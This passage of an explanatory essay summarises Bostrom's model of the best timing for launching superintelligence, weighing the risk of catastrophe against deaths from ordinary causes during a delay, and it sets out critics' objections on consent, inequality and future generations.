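The last row reflects that most people would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Bostrom raises the total of discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power 0.74, a typical estimate from health economics, so doubling the total makes it only about 1.7 times as valuable. This lengthens the waits, but not enough to undo the effect of better lives.

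### What a delay does in each scenario

The results are easier to understand if we divide the scenarios into safe, rescuable and doomed ones, as we did for the safety rule. We again use the model without discounting, with an initial risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, and look at a five-year delay. The rescuable scenarios are the only ones in which the delay determines whether the launch succeeds.

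| Scenarios | Probability | Expected years if launched now | Expected years if launched in five years | Contribution of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 80% | 1,400 | 1,240 | −127.84 |
| Rescuable | 8.2% | 0 | 1,240 | +101.57 |
| Doomed | 11.8% | 0 | 4.7 | +0.56 |
| Total | 100% | 1,120 | 1,094 | −25.71 |

The delay saves everyone who lives to see the launch in the rescuable scenarios, and in the doomed ones it gives people a few more years. But nearly 12 percent of people die of ordinary causes while they wait, and in the safe scenarios they would otherwise have lived for centuries. These deaths are the main harm of the delay, and they make it a bad choice overall. If the initial risk is 50 percent, the same delay loses 80 years in the safe scenarios but gains 254 in the rescuable ones, so it is clearly a good choice.

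The safe scenarios, in which humanity survives whatever happens, don't meet the condition for cancelling out, because who lives and who dies in them depends on the delay. With them included, the best wait ranges from nothing at an initial risk of 1 percent to 15.9 years at 99 percent. If they were dropped, the best wait would be almost 16 years at either level of risk, because an immediate launch is certain to fail in all the scenarios that remain.

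### Pausing late and testing

Bostrom thinks safety research will go fastest once developers have the finished system to study. In one version of his model, the risk falls by 70 percent a year for the first few months after that point, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent a year for the next five years, and 2 percent a year after that. If the system is ready now and the initial risk is 20 or 50 percent, the best pause is 1.3 years, when the 25 percent stage ends. If the initial risk is 80 percent, the best pause is 6.3 years, when the 5 percent stage ends. He therefore suggests moving quickly until the system exists and pausing just before wide deployment.

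Testing can improve on any fixed launch date because it helps developers tell the scenarios apart. They can launch early if a system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. Bostrom models a crude test that a system with a 30 percent risk fails 30 percent of the time, and he assumes that nobody knows the initial risk. In one case, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3.0 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. Both changes are improvements by the model's standard, but only if the people in charge act on the test results.

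### Old and young, sick and healthy

Treating everyone as an average person with 40 years left obscures a conflict of interest between older and younger people. Suppose half the population can expect another 10 years and the other half another 60, and the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. By Bostrom's basic formula, the older group does best by waiting about four months and the younger group by waiting almost 13 years. During a five-year delay, 39 percent of the older group would die of ordinary causes, compared with 8 percent of the younger. An immediate launch would expose both groups to the same risk of sudden death, but the younger people would have six times as many ordinary years to lose.

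Sick people are in much the same position as old ones. People whose lives are poor or miserable also have less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom concludes that giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier launch, though he doesn't calculate by how much. He thinks people in poor countries can expect fewer remaining years on average, even though their populations are younger, because life expectancy there is so much lower.

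The argument depends on what makes someone badly off. If people who have already lived a long time count as fortunate, the young deserve more weight. Bostrom rejects this with the example of a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will each die at 30 without a drug, when there is only one dose. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim to it. Another view is that a life is complete at about 70 and that further years add little. This would favour a much later launch, since the old would gain little from an early one that could take a great deal from the young. Bostrom replies that old age seems less worth having mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. Even now, more than two thirds of hospital patients over 80 in one study would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

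Bostrom identifies the worse off mainly by their prospects, meaning how long they can expect to live without superintelligence. Judging by outcomes instead can reverse his conclusion. In the example with two equal groups, adding up expected years gives a best wait of 4.2 years. Adding up the square roots of each person's *expected* remaining years shortens the wait to 3.7 years, because the older group has worse prospects and so gets more weight. Taking the square root of the years each person *actually* gets, then averaging over scenarios, lengthens it to 4.7 years. The worst off are now those who die soonest, including everyone killed by a failed launch, so a few more years before a possible catastrophe count for more.

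The same choice affects the last row of the earlier table. In that row, Bostrom applies the diminishing-value curve separately to the average life people get if the launch succeeds and the average if it fails. This treats deaths during the wait as if they shortened everyone's life slightly, when some people lose centuries and others lose nothing. Applying the curve to each person's actual life shortens the wait in the middle column from 8.4 to about 7.6 years. Applying it to each person's overall expectation would leave the wait at 6.7 years, since everyone in that model has the same prospects.

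### Objections and replies

Most critics object to counting only people who are alive today. One forum reader argued that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have risked everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replies that he doesn't endorse the restriction all things considered, but sees it as one part of a more plausible view and worth studying separately. He adds that governments act more as if they cared about existing citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live.

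In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom, a mathematician who has long written about AI risk, calls Bostrom's statement of the paper's limits a "deniability clause". He holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this analysis first and leaving the one about future generations for later. He also objects that the model uses people's well-being in place of their preferences. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of being killed by AI in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. An assessor who overrules such people for their own good is being paternalistic.

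His other complaint is that the paper doesn't mention consent. Haggstrom thinks requiring everyone's agreement may go too far, since it would amount to a ban, but he would ask for the support of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom replied to a similar objection online that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but can still benefit from an analysis of the risks. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't show that a company may launch when the result favours launching. The paper also says that its analysis alone doesn't support any particular policy.

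Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk could also stand for the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. A reader asked about a deal that would certainly kill 97 percent of people and give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each. Life expectancy is the same as in a gamble with a 97 percent chance that everyone dies, but most people would find the deal appalling. The reader added that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble is worse, because the deal leaves survivors who can have children.

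Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when launching raises life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable. He also said that killing a random part of the population may be wrong in a way that allowing technological progress isn't, and that some people care about the extreme inequality the deal would create. Fleurbaey's equally distributed equivalent makes this last point precise. If everyone in each group lives exactly the average time, the shared gamble is worth 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, slightly more than the 40 years of ordinary life. The certain deal is worth only (0.03 × √1,400)² = 1.26 years. Someone using this method can therefore accept the gamble and reject the deal, as long as future generations don't count.

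Other readers complained that the paper gives no probability that medicine will greatly extend life without superintelligence, though Bostrom does calculate what would happen if it did. Suppose the system is ready now, the initial risk is 80 percent, and ordinary death rates immediately fall to the level that a successful launch would bring. The best pause then rises from 6.3 to 18 years, or to 33.8 years if the discount rate is 1.5 percent instead of 3. In the basic model, which has no discounting and no improvement in the quality of life, delay would make no difference in the safe scenarios, because everyone could expect 1,400 years of life either way. Only the rescuable and doomed scenarios would then matter, and both favour waiting.

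Bostrom agreed online that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but noted that it has been slow so far. He also suggested that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which is another reason to pause late rather than early. But the critics are right that the probability of medical progress matters, because the longer the proposed delay, the less plausible it is that death rates will stay the same throughout.

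### Counting future generations

Even a modest concern for future people makes the wait much longer. One reader recalculated the basic model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. With an initial risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, they would wait 11 years instead of 8 months. They could still expect about 1,000 more years of life, and the risk at launch would be about 6 percent instead of 19. People willing to give up half their life expectancy would wait at least 28 years in every case the reader examined.

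At the other extreme, suppose that only humanity's survival matters. Individual deaths during a delay then don't count, because new people replace those who die. The only reason to hurry is the chance that something else ends humanity first. If that chance is 0.1 percent a year, and a successful launch would remove it, the best wait is 29 years, by which time the risk from AI has fallen below 1 percent. Delay still causes a loss in the safe scenarios, but the loss is now 0.1 percent a year instead of 2.5 percent.

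This makes the other dangers much more important to the decision. If they have a 1 percent chance of ending humanity each year, the best wait falls from 29 years to about 8, which is shorter than the wait chosen by people who would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy. To decide when to launch, someone who cares only about humanity's survival therefore needs to know about more than AI, including how likely a pandemic or a nuclear war is to end humanity during the delay and whether superintelligence would prevent it.
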